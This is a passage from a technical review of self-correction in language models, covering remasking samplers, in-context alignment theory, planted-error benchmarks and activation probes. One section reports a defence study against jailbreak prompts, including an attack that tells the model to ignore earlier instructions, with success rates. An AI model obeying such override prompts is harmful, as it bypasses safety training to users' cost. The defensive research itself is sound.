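| Random remasking (ReMDM) | 26.2 | 42.5 | 19.7 | 32.9 |
| Remasking the tokens least certain when filled (ReMDM-conf) | 25.6 | 36.6 | 20.1 | 32.5 |
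| PRISM | 28.0 | 42.7 | 21.8 | 32.3 |

With 256 steps, PRISM beat random remasking by about two points on both benchmarks. With 1,024 steps, the two methods were level on HumanEval, and random remasking was slightly ahead on MBPP. So the learned score was useful here mainly when time was short. (They also chose the number of tokens to remask by its results on these same benchmarks, for all the remasking methods.)

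PRISM corrected 19 of 26 syntax errors on HumanEval, including an "elif" with no condition, but it also rewrote one correct program so that it fails when a list becomes empty. A PRISM-trained model could also correct the original LLaDA's output, raising its HumanEval score from 23.2% to 34.1%. This fits the theory, because a token's quality depends on the data and not on the model that wrote it.

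RemeDi scores much higher on HumanEval, at 71.3% before reinforcement learning and 73.2% after, but it used different training data. In a controlled comparison, Huang and colleagues found that training on random errors added 1.8 points on HumanEval and 2.6 on MATH-500 over ordinary fine-tuning. Their reinforcement learning then rewards the final answer and trains the model's choices of which tokens to fill and which to remask. The confidence score for each token doesn't need to be an accurate probability, because this training can adjust it in whatever way leads to better answers.

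### What "provable" covers

The theorem behind PRISM covers only the quality score, and repeatedly remasking and refilling tokens generally does not produce texts with the right probabilities. Suppose that in some sentence 90% of writers use "big" and 10% use "large", and the model predicts these probabilities exactly. "Large" has a quality score of 0.1, so a sampler that remasks low-scoring tokens will remask it and refill the blank. "Large" then appears only 1% of the time, and after another round 0.1%. A sampler that chose the position independently of the word there would keep the proportions at 90% and 10%.

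Remasking a valid word that has many alternatives doesn't hurt a single sentence, because the model will pick another valid word, as Kim and colleagues argue, but it can still harm the whole distribution. Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIRA*, found that PRISM keeps choosing the same low-scoring positions and that its text loses variety over long runs. They leave the training objective unchanged and choose the tokens to remask partly at random, with low-scoring tokens more likely. This preserved variety but raised perplexity.

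NAVIRA also runs the model a second time after remasking. In PRISM, one pass both finds the bad tokens and fills other blanks, so the new tokens depend on tokens the sampler is about to remove. The extra pass made the text more fluent even when Fomenko and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of passes.

Kim and colleagues tested another remedy: learning the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position instead of a single score. The sampler can then distinguish a wrong token from one that merely has many alternatives. With twice as much training and an adjustment for the number of alternatives, this version raised MAUVE at 64 steps from 0.132 to 0.195. At 1,024 steps it scored about the same as the original.

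Some theories cover the whole process. In *Neural Continuous-Time Markov Chain*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat text generation as a series of random changes, and have the network learn separately when a token should change and what it should become. They prove that their loss equals the KL divergence between the ideal process and the learned one, plus a constant. A model that reaches the minimum possible loss has therefore learned the ideal process, at least in continuous time. A sampler that takes a few large steps departs from continuous time because it changes several tokens at once.

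Schiff and colleagues give a condition under which repeated filling, correcting and remasking settles on the right distribution. Roughly, the corrector must draw whole texts with their exact probabilities given the draft. A network that predicts each position separately can't do that when words depend on one another. For example, suppose the draft contains no useful information and the correct text is "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. Predicting the two words separately can reintroduce the error "New Angeles".

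Even a perfect process would only reproduce the distribution of its training text, and an improbable token in that text doesn't necessarily make a statement false. In Sudoku, improbable tokens are also wrong, but in ordinary writing a common misconception can score well and a surprising fact badly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't fully capture global errors such as faulty reasoning. In one of their examples, a program had to read musical notes that were each written with several characters, but it read the text one character at a time. Each line looked normal, and PRISM left the program unchanged.

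In one published correction from GIDD, the model had written that Alice has 5 apples, gives 2 of them to Bob and is left with zero. The last number is wrong, but the model changed the "2" to "all", which also makes the sentence consistent.

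## How a transformer could revise answers in context

A model's weights don't change while it answers a question, so a revision can only improve on the draft through how the model processes the text in its context. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, could treat earlier attempts and their scores as a small training set and run gradient descent on them as it processes them. They call this *in-context alignment*.

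### Attempts and scores as a training set

After some rounds of self-correction, the context contains a query, several responses and a judgement of each. Wang and colleagues write each attempt as a triple $(x,y_i,r_i)$ of query, response and reward. The reward can come from a person, a program or the model itself.

To make the problem tractable, the analysis replaces language with linear regression. The query $x$ is a unit vector, the responses are also vectors, and the right answer is $y^*=W^*x$ for some unknown matrix $W^*$. The model's current prediction is $Wx$. The context contains only attempts, possibly all wrong, with scores that rank them, whereas earlier theories of learning from context assumed that it contains correct examples.

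Number the responses from best to worst. With two responses, a good prediction should be closer to $y_1$ than to $y_2$, and the Bradley-Terry model turns this into a probability. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to $N$ responses by picking the best of all of them, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{e^{-\|Wx-y_k\|^2}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N}e^{-\|Wx-y_j\|^2}}$$

The loss is $-\log P$. For $N=2$ it is the Bradley-Terry loss.

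### One gradient step with two attention heads

Let $\beta_j$ be the probability that the current model gives to response $j$ being the better of two. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the prediction by

$$\Delta Wx=2\eta\,(y_1-\beta_1y_1-\beta_2y_2)=2\eta\,\beta_2\,(y_1-y_2)$$

The prediction moves in the direction from the worse response to the better one, and it moves further if the model ranked them incorrectly.

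A transformer can't change $W$ while it reads. But the loss depends only on the differences $Wx-y_j$, so moving every response by $-\Delta Wx$ has the same effect on it as moving the prediction by $+\Delta Wx$:

$$y_i'=y_i-2\eta\,y_1+2\eta\,(\beta_1y_1+\beta_2y_2)$$

An attention layer can do this. In an attention head, each token takes a weighted average of information from the other tokens, with weights that come from a softmax, and the layer adds the result to what the token already held. The first head multiplies the rewards by a large constant before the softmax, so nearly all the weight falls on the best response. With rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of 20, the better response gets 99.8% of it. The second head uses the negative squared distances $-\|Wx-y_j\|^2$, which makes its weights exactly the $\beta_j$. The layer then multiplies the first head's output by $-2\eta$ and the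 second's by $2\eta$. (The match is exact only as the constant goes to infinity, and the proof needs some preparatory computation to supply the squared distances.)

Suppose the right answer is 5, the responses are 4 and 2, the prediction is 3, and $\eta=0.25$. Both responses are at distance 1 from the prediction, so $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.5$. The first head returns 4, which contributes $-2$, and the second returns 3, which contributes $1.5$. Each response therefore changes by $-0.5$, to 3.5 and 1.5. This has the same effect as moving the prediction from 3 to 3.5, and it raises the probability of the correct ranking from 50% to 88%. A slot holding the model's own guess would also fall by 0.5, to 2.5, when it should rise to 3.5, so the output layer has to reverse the sign of the change.

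But a better ranking doesn't guarantee a better answer. With only these two responses, the loss keeps falling as the prediction rises, so it has no minimum. After more than 700 steps, the prediction would pass 5 and keep rising. Attempts on both sides of the answer prevent this. With responses of 4, 7 and 1, the Plackett-Luce loss has its minimum at about 4.54, which is closer to 5 than any of the attempts.

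### Why more attempts need more blocks

With $N$ responses, the gradient has $N-1$ terms. Each contains the best of the remaining responses and a weighted average of them all. Softmax attention easily finds the highest reward but not the second highest, so Wang and colleagues give each term its own transformer block, with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

In each block, two heads compute the term as before. A third head subtracts the highest reward from all the rewards. The feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately and can apply a threshold, then identifies the top attempt. It gives that attempt a very low reward and moves a working copy of its response far away, so later blocks ignore it. The changes from $N-1$ blocks add up to one gradient step, so $K$ steps require $K(N-1)$ blocks.

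The threshold has a flaw. The feed-forward layer recognises the top attempt because attention slightly underestimates the highest reward, and the proof sets the layer's weights according to the size of that underestimate. But this size varies with the rewards, so strictly the weights fit only some contexts. Adding a small fixed margin to the threshold would solve the problem whenever the rewards differ by more than that margin.

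The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that any training objective would find them. It also assumes the rewards are given. This skips the hardest part of intrinsic self-correction, because a model with no verification gap has no useful rewards to supply. The construction needs the stated number of blocks, but Wang and colleagues don't prove that a shallower network would fail.

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the growth in depth by combining several expert transformers into one wide network. The network selects an expert, generates a response, receives a verifier's score and selects again. In the paper's example, it uses the scores to identify which numerical method solves a differential equation most accurately. With more attempts, its expected shortfall from the best expert shrinks towards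 zero, whereas independent samples never improve. The network needs only a constant number of layers more than the experts, but its width grows in proportion to the number of experts. This is also an existence result, and it requires a real verifier.

### Tests on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 network with 20 layers on random regression problems. Each context held up to 20 responses, and a response with reward $r_i$ was a mixture of the right answer and noise:

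$$y_i=r_i\,Wx+(1-r_i)\,W_i^-x$$

where $W_i^-$ is a random matrix. They trained the network on the Plackett-Luce loss and compared its predictions with those of a linear model fitted to the same context by gradient descent.

Gradient descent did better with few responses, and the transformer did slightly better with about 14 or more. Replacing some of the rewards with random numbers made both much less accurate. The transformer did much worse with 5 layers, and adding layers beyond 15 helped little. It failed or nearly failed without softmax or without feed-forward layers. It did badly with one attention head and about equally well with three, four and six, which matches the three heads in the construction.

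These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for this particular circuit. Nobody examined the trained weights, and removing major components would harm a transformer on many tasks. The single-head network was probably also narrower, because each head had a fixed size.

The task also doesn't require ranking. Multiplying each response by its reward, averaging the results and multiplying by three gives the right answer on average. The expected squared error relative to the answer's size is about $1.1/N$ for $N$ responses, or 5.5% for 20. A single layer of linear attention could compute this estimate, so the network without softmax may have failed because it was hard to train. The transformer's small lead over gradient descent also suggests that it may have learned a different rule.

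### Checking as Context

Wang and colleagues also tried a simple prompting method, Checking as Context, on two chat models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. The model answers, reviews its answer and then answers again with the review in its context. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, the second answers were better for both models in every category except physical appearance on Llama 2. Vicuna improved most in the categories where its reviews were most accurate.

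In a direct test of the review's role, Vicuna received reviews based on the correct answers, with a growing share replaced by false ones. Final accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of false reviews rose. With correct reviews, accuracy improved for up to three rounds, but with the model's own reviews it began to decline after about one round. A Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters couldn't improve even with correct reviews, so using criticism also takes some ability.

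The other test was defence against prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On 100 harmful requests, three kinds of attack succeeded 90–95% of the time on Vicuna without a defence, and 0–29% of the time with the best version of the method. On Llama 2, the method cut their success rate from 12–41% to zero, but a simple reminder to behave safely worked equally well.

The wording of the prompts mattered a great deal. For one kind of attack, which tells the model to ignore earlier instructions, repeating the request after the review reduced the success rate on Vicuna only from 91% to 88%, whereas asking the model to refine its answer reduced it to 29%. The review prompt was also a leading question, which suggested that the response was harmful and that the model shouldn't provide it. A model could well refuse after such a question without judging its draft.

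### The rival account: a prompt that shifts a concept

Another theory of self-correction gives the instruction most of the credit. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024) proposed that a correction prompt activates a *latent concept*, the moral orientation underlying a text, and that this makes the model less uncertain about what to write. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, develop the idea. They start from

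$$p(y_t\mid x_t)=\sum_{c\in\{C_p,C_n\}}p(y_t\mid c,x_t)\,p(c\mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ contains the question, the earlier responses and the instructions, $C_p$ is the moral concept and $C_n$ the immoral one. Repeated instructions make $C_p$ more probable until it stabilises, and the responses then settle down.

The equation is the standard rule for averaging over cases, so it doesn't imply that uncertainty falls. Suppose the model always gives the same stereotyped answer under $C_n$, but is equally likely to give either of two acceptable answers under $C_p$. Moving from $C_n$ to $C_p$ then raises its uncertainty from 0 to 1 bit. Support for the theory therefore has to come from experiments.

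Liu and colleagues ran 5 or 10 rounds of revision on six tasks, including removing toxic language and answering questions about images. They used Zephyr-7B for text and GPT-4 for images. Performance improved on every task and then levelled off, usually after one round for multiple-choice questions and later for free text. The 2024 version reports that it levelled off within six rounds on average. But under the two-state model, accuracy would also level off if CL and CS were constant, whatever happens inside the network. Liu and colleagues also didn't test reasoning, where prompted revision had often made answers worse.

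The measurements inside Zephyr are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a separate set of toxic comments and measured how closely the model's internal states matched the classifier's non-toxic direction. Moral instructions moved the states towards that direction, and immoral ones moved them away. An immoral instruction in round 2, 5 or 8 immediately made the states more toxic, even after earlier moral instructions. The activated concept therefore lasts only as long as the moral instructions continue, although Liu and colleagues call it irreversible.

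Uncertainty also fell over the rounds, but it kept falling after performance had levelled off, which fits poorly with a theory that lower uncertainty causes the levelling. To link the two quantities, Liu and colleagues used the change in concept between two rounds to predict whether uncertainty rose or fell, and were right 83% of the time. They describe the link as causal, but both quantities drift over the rounds, so a classifier could do well just by recognising which round came later. Comparing different conversations at the same two rounds would be a better test.

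The two accounts differ on how much the content of a review should matter. If only the instruction matters, a false review should do little harm, yet false reviews steadily lowered Vicuna's accuracy on BBQ. This doesn't rule out the concept account, because the verdict "biased" is itself a kind of instruction. A general instruction can also be enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B gave 99.3% unbiased answers to questions about age when told to avoid stereotypes and reason step by step, compared with 98.8% when given feedback from a stronger model. The right answer to all of those questions was that the text didn't provide the information needed, so general caution would be enough. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model.

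### Whether training produces such a circuit

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, prove something about a training objective, which the existence theorems don't. In their setting, a model repeatedly chooses one of $K$ actions and sees a noisy reward. A teacher algorithm scores each action by its total reward so far, minus a fixed cost for every time it has been tried, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the cost is 0.5, one action has earned 1 in three tries, and another has earned 1 in a single try. Their scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the second action gets 73% of the probability. (The full algorithm also scales the scores down over time and adds some random exploration.)

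They then train a single layer of linear attention to imitate the teacher's scores, by minimising

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\sum_t\big\|\mathrm{Proj}\big(\hat s_{t+1}-s^{\text{teacher}}_{t+1}\big)\big\|_\Gamma^2$$

The projection removes any constant added to all the scores, since such a constant doesn't change the probabilities. The matrix $\Gamma$ gives more weight to errors that would change the policy more. If the teacher explores enough relative to the noise, the layer that minimises this loss reproduces the teacher's policy exactly after any history, including histories with reward functions absent from training. With a large enough finite dataset, the same holds with high probability for any given history. The loss also bounds the KL divergence between teacher and student from above and below, so ordinary imitation training has the same optimum.

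Imitating a teacher algorithm that improves with feedback can therefore produce a network that also improves with feedback. It is much less clear that ordinary text contains such a teacher. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum, though in a small experiment with ten actions the trained layer matched the teacher to within numerical precision. Yu and colleagues don't claim that a deployed language model runs this algorithm.

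They also prove that, if the learning rate is small enough, the expected effect of a single wrong reward on the policy fades as the history grows. For typical values in their experiment, the bound on this effect falls to about 16% of its initial size by the time the history is ten times as long. The result doesn't cover a critic that keeps making the same mistake.

The practical method adds summaries of earlier solutions to the context, each labelled by whether its answer matched the majority. It chooses the summaries that make the model's next answers least varied. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11% to 30%. Accuracy was 19% without the labels and 6% without the selection step.

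Heads that respond to scores may already exist in ordinary pretrained models. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) construct a single linear attention layer that sums earlier outputs weighted by their scores, much as REINFORCE weights its updates. If the average score is subtracted from each score, two responses push the prediction in the direction $y_1-y_2$, the same direction as in the Bradley-Terry step. Adding more responses doesn't require more layers, because the construction doesn't need to rank them.

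They then gave five open models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families eight of their own outputs with scores. On tasks built from the math benchmark GSM8K and the reading benchmark DROP, outputs with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.74. In each model, roughly 4–5% of the attention heads they counted seemed to track the scores. Halving the output of these heads weakened the link between score and probability by 31–42%, while halving the output of random heads changed it by less than 5%.

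One control is hard to interpret. The outputs appeared in order of score, so a head could track position rather than score. When Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores, the heads' correlation with the scores dropped to nearly zero, and they took this as proof that the heads read the scores. But a head that reads the displayed scores should still correlate with them after shuffling. The control supports their conclusion only if they compared the heads with the original scores, and they don't report which scores they used.

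The behavioural evidence is stronger. Ten rounds of revision on DROP raised the score, on a scale of 0 to 1, by 0.19 when the context included scores and by only 0.02 when it didn't. All of these scores came from the benchmark's own measure, so the models didn't have to judge the answers themselves.

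## Experiments on how trained models detect and fix errors

A model that turns a wrong draft into a right answer may have detected and fixed the error, or it may have answered the question again and happened to get it right. Accuracy before and after revision doesn't distinguish the two. An experiment has to measure whether the model rejects wrong drafts more often than right ones, whether it can find the right answer after identifying a draft as wrong, and how accurately it answers without a draft.

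### Noticing, fixing and answering again

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 709 four-option mathematics questions and then revise their answers. The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet revision changed accuracy by at most about two points.

Tao and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the models notice errors on this task. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that ignored its draft could produce the same pattern. Suppose that on some question a model picks the right option 80% of the time and one particular wrong option otherwise. If it answers again without using its draft, it will change a right answer 20% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time. It is then four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, even though it notices no errors and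 its average accuracy stays the same.

To test error correction separately, the researchers told each model when its answer was wrong, without revealing the right one. Guessing among the other three options would give the right answer 33% of the time. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B were right only 17% of the time, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. Being told that an answer was wrong was far from enough for the weaker models to correct it.

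Tao and colleagues attribute the failure of revision to the draft, which adds no information about the answer. But human annotators got no outside information either, and their average accuracy on the same task rose from 83% to 88%. The prompt may matter too. It presented the draft as another annotator's work for the model to agree or disagree with, so the experiment didn't quite test self-correction.

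### Taking the draft away

Removing the draft is the most direct way to test whether a revision depends on it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with no draft in the context and with one wrong draft, which the prompt told them to check. The drafts came from the three strongest open models on each task. The table gives accuracy in percent on 13 hard problems from AIME 2025 and on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24.

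| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 77.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 78.5 | 43.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 78.3 | 41.6 |

The draft made these models' answers worse, so they were not just answering the question again. In the Game of 24, one can measure how close two solutions are by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. The new solutions were closer to the wrong draft than solutions written without it were. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect.

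Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at responses where the model had correctly judged, on its own, that the draft was wrong. On these, two Nemotron models did about as well as they did without a draft, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. So even when a model notices an error in a draft, the draft can still lead it to make a similar one.

Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, studied what models copy when they review a draft. Each question asked for a percentage based on a 15-row ledger, and each draft listed two amounts and a proposed answer. The researchers altered one or both amounts but left the proposed answer correct. Qwen3-14B could solve 21 of the 24 questions from scratch. On those 21, when told to take the amounts from the ledger again, it kept the correct answer in only 2 of 63 cases. In the other 61, its review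 began by repeating the altered amounts. When told only to check the calculation, it kept the correct answer in 56 cases.

Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, also began many of its reviews with the altered amounts, but it reached the right answer in all 72 cases when allowed longer reviews of up to 512 tokens. A model that gets the first line of its review wrong may therefore still correct the error later.

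### What planted errors can and can't show

Error injection lets researchers show a model the same mistake in different settings, but models tend to correct planted errors more easily than their own. Du and colleagues compared 26 naturally wrong drafts with planted errors on the same questions. When asked for a general review, the model repaired 7 of the natural drafts and 14 of the planted ones. When told to return to the source, it repaired 16 natural drafts and 18 planted ones.

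Diab's small cursor models usually deleted a word they had just repeated, but they deleted a random word 14–19% of the time and a plausible substitute only 5% of the time, barely more often than a correct word. A model's own mistakes are usually plausible, because it tends to write words to which it assigns high probability.

### The blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses planted errors to test whether models that fail to correct themselves lack the ability or have it but don't use it. Each model is shown the same error in two places. In the internal condition, the error is in the model's own response, and the model continues from there. In the external condition, the error is in the user's message, and the model replies. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted error is "The answer is 3." The model stopped after that sentence when it was in its own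 response, but corrected the answer to 2 when it was in the user's message.

The *self-correction blind spot* compares the rates at which the model reaches the right final answer:

$$1-\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{error in the model's response})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

Tsui measured the blind spot as the relative drop in accuracy from the external condition to the internal one. A model that gets 80% right in the external condition and 28% in the internal one has a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. The tests used trivial questions, grade-school problems with inserted errors, and solutions containing real mistakes by other language models.

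Appending "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of errors in its own response, and appending "Wait" raised this to 86.8%. With reasoning mode on, it recovered from 84.3%.

These results show that models often don't reach right answers they could reach. The results are weaker evidence that models recognise an error in a user's message but overlook the same error in their own response. A user's message calls for a reply, so the model can answer the question afresh, and a right answer counts as a correction whether or not the model recognised the error. When the error is in its own response, the model may have nothing left to write. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of whose turn it is to write.

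Every item also contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. Ding and colleagues found that adding the word to a reasoning model's ordinary responses can change right answers to wrong ones as well as fix wrong ones.

The effect looks much smaller on natural mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught 4.3–10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that models had the knowledge to catch, though some of these successes may again come from answering a second time. Models left the great majority uncorrected whether the errors appeared as their own or as the user's, so the main obstacle for natural errors may well be lack of ability.

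### Training data and the role of the speaker

Tsui's explanation for the blind spot is that ordinary training data contains almost no examples of correction. In five datasets for training chat models, the median response contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. (Reasoning traces are also much longer, which accounts for part of the difference.)

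As a test, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of which were not about mathematics. The blind spot on the three test sets, which are largely mathematical, fell by 76%. Before training, the blind spot on the grade-school problems was 97%, so the model recovered from at most 3% of errors in its own responses. After training, it recovered from 36%. This is good evidence that such data can reduce the blind spot, but it doesn't prove that a lack of such data caused it.

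Tsui also looked for the difference inside two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by averaging how their activations at the end of the error differed between the two conditions. This average is a direction in activation space, and adding or subtracting it while the model runs can *steer* the model. Shifting activations in the internal condition towards the external one made both models correct more errors, and a direction computed on grade-school problems also worked on the other sets. Random directions of the same size generally had little effect.

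At high strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error. This suggests that the direction partly signals that it is time to reply, which fits the worry about fresh answers. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work some other way. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) goes further and argues that the speaker's role is the main factor, with "Wait" being incidental. It also finds that a model may be able to revise the content of its reasoning even when it doesn't explicitly flag the error.

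### Errors planted in the middle of a solution

Silver and colleagues describe self-correction within a single response as robust, which seems to contradict Tsui. Like Tsui, they inserted errors into the model's own response, but they did so partway through a solution, so the model still had to finish it and would often come across the relevant facts again. In one case, the inserted error was an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B started calculating with that rate, then noted that the problem specified 1.2.

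Another difference is that Silver and colleagues compared accuracy after a planted error with accuracy when there was no error, whereas Tsui compared it with accuracy when the error came from the user. For Llama 3.3 70B, the one model for which both sets of figures are at hand, the results are fairly close. On grade-school problems, it lost 55% of its normal accuracy after planted errors in Silver and colleagues' test, and Tsui measured a blind spot of 69%. On competition problems, the figures are 30% and 32%. Much of the disagreement is about whether to stress the errors that models recover from or those they don't.

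Recovery can also depend on who wrote the surrounding text. The reasoning model QwQ recovered on 66.4% of grade-school problems when it had written the start of the solution itself, but on only 24.0% when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's habit of checking depends on its own writing style. Llama 3.3 showed no such drop. Most of Tsui's planted errors are also in text that the tested model didn't write, so unfamiliar style could partly explain the blind spot in some models.

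### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They multiply together the matrices that describe how a small change in the model's internal state carries over from one step to the next. The *spectral radius* $\rho$ of the product, the size of its largest eigenvalue, says whether such a change eventually grows or dies out. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho\ge1$, and that a word such as "Wait" overcomes it exactly when its relative effect $\kappa$ on the state satisfies

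$$\kappa>\kappa^\star=\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The proof doesn't support this. In the proof, the word changes the largest eigenvalue to $\rho+\kappa(1+\rho)$ in the worst case, and this value must be below 1. That gives $\kappa<\kappa^\star$, but the inequality in the theorem is reversed.

The theorem also fails wherever the blind spot is supposed to occur, because $\rho$ is at least 1 there and the threshold is zero or negative, which would mean that any word works. For Llama-3-8B, with a reported $\rho$ of 1.31, the threshold is −0.13. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in this range and say that the model would first need reinforcement learning, although "Wait" works without any training. Their check against Tsui's result uses $\rho=0.95$, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot.

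Another problem with the account of the blind spot is that it treats an external error as fixed text and an internal one as a disturbance in the model's state, although in Tsui's experiment both are fixed text that the experimenter inserted. The reported match between $\rho$ and measured blind spots could be at most an unexplained correlation.

### Recovering while being steered off topic

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* disturbs the model's activations instead of its text. The researchers asked five models to explain everyday topics and, at every token, steered their activations towards something unrelated. They chose the steering directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each tending to respond to one kind of content. Another model split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started again,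 and scored each attempt out of 100.

In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while it was steered by turning up a feature for body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75. Under steering, this model restarted its answer in 7.4% of responses and improved it in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

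To find features involved in this recovery, the researchers compared normal question-answer pairs with shuffled ones and picked 26 features that responded differently. Setting these to zero cut the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while first attempts stayed about as good. The effect held on new questions, and zeroing random features that were equally active did not reduce recovery. The features therefore contribute to restarting, but about three quarters of the restarts remained when they were zeroed. Only about half of them were more active on off-topic text, so they don't form a simple error detector.

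In another test, the researchers separated detecting errors from fixing them by copying the off-topic text into the same model without steering and letting it continue. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases and improved in about 95% of those, compared with 2–3% and about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model does not need to detect the disturbance in its activations. Continued steering mainly made the correction harder.

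After restarting, the model resisted the steering better than one would expect from the preceding text alone. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the correction, and 54.5 after the model's natural correction. The correction's wording may be a stronger cue than a generic passage, so these scores don't establish a separate internal mechanism.

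The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented responses that start off topic, admit the error and recover. The loss was computed only on the recovery, and these examples made up 10% to 90% of the data. As that percentage rose, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the response stayed flat. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track had a similar effect. It raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, while the success rate stayed about the same.

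Tsui's fine-tuning, by contrast, led to more correct answers. One likely reason is that the model can work normally after a planted error, whereas steering continues to interfere. The steering experiments also used only one training recipe and never trained the model under steering. They show that a model can learn to announce corrections without getting better at making them, but they don't rule out that training could teach both.

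### An internal signal of error

A model already has some of the information it needs to judge its answer before anyone asks it to. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge each answer and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones, so it could partly tell them apart. But when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, whether or not it had rejected the first.

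The model always wrote its most probable answer, so luck in sampling can't explain the gain, although the second prompt was different, which can itself change the most probable answer. The gain is also larger than one would expect from the tiny verification gap that Song and colleagues found on factual questions, but their models had no instruction training.

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations at the line break immediately after the answer. The model reads from left to right, so these activations can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later request to check. The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

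| Predicting, among wrong answers | Best prediction from the model's outputs | Probe at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model rejects the answer | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether the model changes the answer | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed answer is right | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The probability the model had given to a wrong answer did not predict whether it would reject that answer (0.48). Its judgement must therefore draw on something other than the log-probability that the sharpening theorems use as a self-reward. In this test, the signal for fixing errors was much weaker than the signal for noticing them, though the fixing signal was stronger for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77) and on a task about whether one sentence follows from another (0.86).

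A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on the model's input and activations. They blanked out the answer in the input, which nearly destroyed the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in one middle layer, brought back about 74% of that ability. Restoring them at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could read the signal there too. Deleting the activations at the line break alone also had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

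They suggest using the signal to decide which answers a model should revise. The signal could help pick out doubtful answers, but with a score of 0.61 it is a poor guide to which ones the model can fix. Turning internal knowledge into better output has proved difficult elsewhere. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, 2026) reports that probes on a Qwen model distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98, far better than the model's own answers did. Steering the model with features linked to hazards corrected none of its errors, and the other methods tested corrected a minority at best.
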